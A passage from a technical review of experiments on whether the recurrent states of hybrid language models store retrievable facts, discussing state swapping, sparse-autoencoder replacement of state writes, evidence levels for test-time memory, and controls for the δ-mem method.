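A more direct test of the state is to hide the evidence from attention and leave the state intact. A mask can block every later token from attending to the sentence with the code, or the sentence can fall outside the attention window, as in the hybrids of Hatamizadeh and colleagues. If the model still answers correctly, the information took another route, but not necessarily through a recurrent state. An attention layer may have copied the code into the vector of a nearby token before the sentence left the window, and later layers could then pass it on. The mask has to block such relays too. A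 wrong answer is also inconclusive if the model has never trained with the mask.

### Swapping one state for another

Swapping avoids empty states because both versions come from texts that the model has read normally. Afendulev and colleagues gave a model two contexts, each with a different dictionary and a different instruction about which language to answer in. They then combined the attention cache from the first context with the recurrent state from the second. In at least 99% of cases, the model answered with the value from the first context's dictionary, in the language specified in the second. The division of roles therefore appears even when no component is deleted.

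This result still doesn't prove that the state contained no dictionary values. The cache and state supplied conflicting values, and the experiment shows only which one determined the answer. If the state made its value slightly more probable, a test that records only the model's final answer would miss that effect.

Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) measured such smaller effects in *The Key Handoff*. Their models answer two-step questions. For example, the text gives 17 facts, including that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, and the question is where the ball is. The model has to work out "Alice," a name absent from the question, and then use it as a key to find the garden.

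The experimenters followed this key by copying the vector at the last token of one prompt into another, one layer at a time. A different place would become more probable depending on what the vector carried. This would be Alice's location in the second prompt if the vector carried a key, the place in the same position in the list if it carried a position, and the first prompt's answer if it carried a finished answer. In all twelve models they tested, a layer with attention converted the key into an answer. In Nemotron-H, a hybrid with Mamba-2 layers, attention accounted for about 95% of this conversion on one task, although only four of its 52 layers use attention. Further swaps showed that the recurrent layers carried information about the key to the attention layer that used it.

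Kale and colleagues then asked whether the recurrent layers after the last attention layer could retrieve a fact on their own. They prepared two versions of a memory prompt, one with Alice in the garden and Bob in the kitchen, and one with their places swapped. They ran the original question once with the states from each version, inserting them only into those final recurrent layers. The question in each memory prompt was about an unrelated object in the hall, so a state that carried only its own prompt's answer would make the model favour the hall.

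In four of seven hybrids, the answer shifted towards Alice's location in the inserted state. The ratio of the kitchen's probability to the garden's rose by a factor of 2.7 in Nemotron-H and by smaller factors in the others. Swapping two locations unrelated to the question changed that ratio in Nemotron-H by a factor of only 1.06. When Kale and colleagues rearranged the list so that the key and the position indicated different places, the answer matched the key in both models they tested. These states therefore held facts that later layers could look up.

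The effect rarely decided the answer. If a model gave the garden 20 times the probability of the kitchen, raising the kitchen's relative probability by a factor of 2.7 would still leave the garden about seven times as likely. When the experimenters left out the last attention layer's contribution at the final token, the share of cases in which the place stored in the state was the top answer rose by 22 percentage points in Nemotron-H, but by only 1.4 points in Nemotron-3-Nano.

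These results can be consistent with the zero accuracy that Afendulev and colleagues found, because a shift in odds may leave accuracy unchanged and the two studies used different models. The swap also doesn't show that the recurrent layers could have extracted the facts on their own, because they compute their states from vectors that earlier attention layers have already processed.

None of the models in *The Key Handoff* uses the delta rule, and architecture does not reliably predict which hybrids can read their late states. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 could read its late state, but the 12-billion-parameter model it was derived from could not. Nemotron-H did not do so when the answers were numbers instead of places. Qwen and Kimi models therefore need the same test before anyone can say whether their final recurrent layers retrieve facts.

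### Replacing a single write

In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) made much smaller changes to Gated DeltaNet states. Young trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe each state as a sum of a few patterns from a fixed collection. Each pattern is a product of two vectors, the same form as a single write to the state, so Young could replace the write at one token with the best-matching pattern and let the model continue.

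Replacing a write with the learned pattern kept Qwen3.5-0.8B's next-token probabilities closer to the original than deleting the write did in 92.4% of cases. The test covered 4,851 token positions in three layers, using one head in each. In a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters, the pattern did better than deletion in 88.1% of cases. These results show that the learned patterns reproduce part of what the writes do, and that changes to the state affect Qwen's output even though the model also has attention.

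But doing better than deletion is a low standard, and the patterns don't necessarily correspond to facts. One of Young's example patterns responds to punctuation next to the numbers in a list. Individual writes may also matter little for ordinary prediction. When Young deleted every write at which one large group of patterns was active, the loss on 20 passages rose by 0.005 bits per token, while adding random writes of the same size raised it by 0.226.

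The method also failed to transfer to the larger Qwen3.5-4B, where the patterns did no better than chance at replacing writes. Young attributes this to the way the autoencoder was trained. In one head of plain DeltaNet, the patterns pointed in almost the same direction as the model's writes, with a median cosine similarity of 0.997. The corresponding figures for the Qwen3.5 models were 0.262 at 0.8 billion parameters, 0.152 at 4 billion and 0.085 at 27 billion. A close match in direction makes a pattern a plausible substitute for a write, but only a replacement test can show that it has the same effect.

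Young also derived a formula for how a small addition to the state changes the score of a later token. It multiplies together all the decay gates in between, the addition's match with the later query, and its match with the token's output direction. For the eight patterns tested, the formula explained a median of 98% of the variation in the measured effects. It leaves out the delta rule's overwriting, so it should work best when later keys overlap little with the addition. When Young added large writes at three successive tokens, the chosen words appeared in every continuation, compared with a third without the change. This shows that the state can control the output, though such large writes may not resemble what the model does with ordinary text.

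### What would count as memory

Even when an experiment traces an improvement to the state, the improvement may not amount to memory of a fact. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, propose three levels of evidence for models that change during use:

- S-level evidence shows adaptation to a stream of text or a domain, for example through lower loss on the next passage.
- B-level evidence shows that the model has absorbed information into its state or weights, without fully testing whether it can use that information later.
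- D-level evidence shows that something mentioned briefly after deployment changes later behaviour when the original text is no longer available.

Song and colleagues place TTT layers, LaCT and In-Place TTT at S level because researchers have evaluated these methods mainly on language modelling and long contexts. D-level testing would involve rewording or delaying questions, introducing conflicting information, and checking that unrelated behaviour stays the same. Song and colleagues also require a comparison with a system that stores the same text and retrieves it. A hybrid's attention cache is already such a store, so tests of the hybrid can't provide D-level evidence about its recurrent state while attention still has access to the original text.

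Their own experiment shows why lower loss is not enough. They took one training step on invented facts in Qwen3 models of three sizes, changing only small matrices added to the weights. The loss on the facts and on the correct answers fell, but the models never produced the answers when asked to respond freely. A model can therefore assign the correct answer a higher probability and still not give it. The experiment updated weights rather than a recurrent state, so it can't be used to predict how well a delta-rule state would do.

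### A small state added to an attention model

δ-mem, a method published in 2026, reverses the usual hybrid design by adding a delta-rule state to a frozen attention model. The state is an 8-by-8 matrix, so it holds only 64 numbers and has room for at most eight keys at right angles. Its developers report gains of 1.10 times on average and 1.31 times on MemoryAgentBench, a test that supplies information over many turns of interaction. These ratios don't give the size of the gain in percentage points. An improvement of 1.31 times could mean a rise from 20% to 26% or from 60% to 79%.

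With the original model frozen, any gain must come from the added parts, but those include trained slow weights as well as the state. In Zhang and Deng's translation experiment, an ordinary adapter with fixed weights achieved most of the improvement obtained with a delta-rule memory. A control for δ-mem would keep all the trained additions and hold the state at zero. Loading the state from a different conversation would be a stronger control, because the added layers would receive a realistic state that lacked the relevant facts.

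If δ-mem kept its advantage when given the wrong state, the gain would come mainly from training the added parts. If it lost the advantage, the state would matter, but its 64 numbers might hold a summary of the topic or the expected form of the answer instead of particular facts. To check whether the state holds facts, researchers would have to test the model on details that attention can no longer access and compare it with a model that retrieves those details from stored text.
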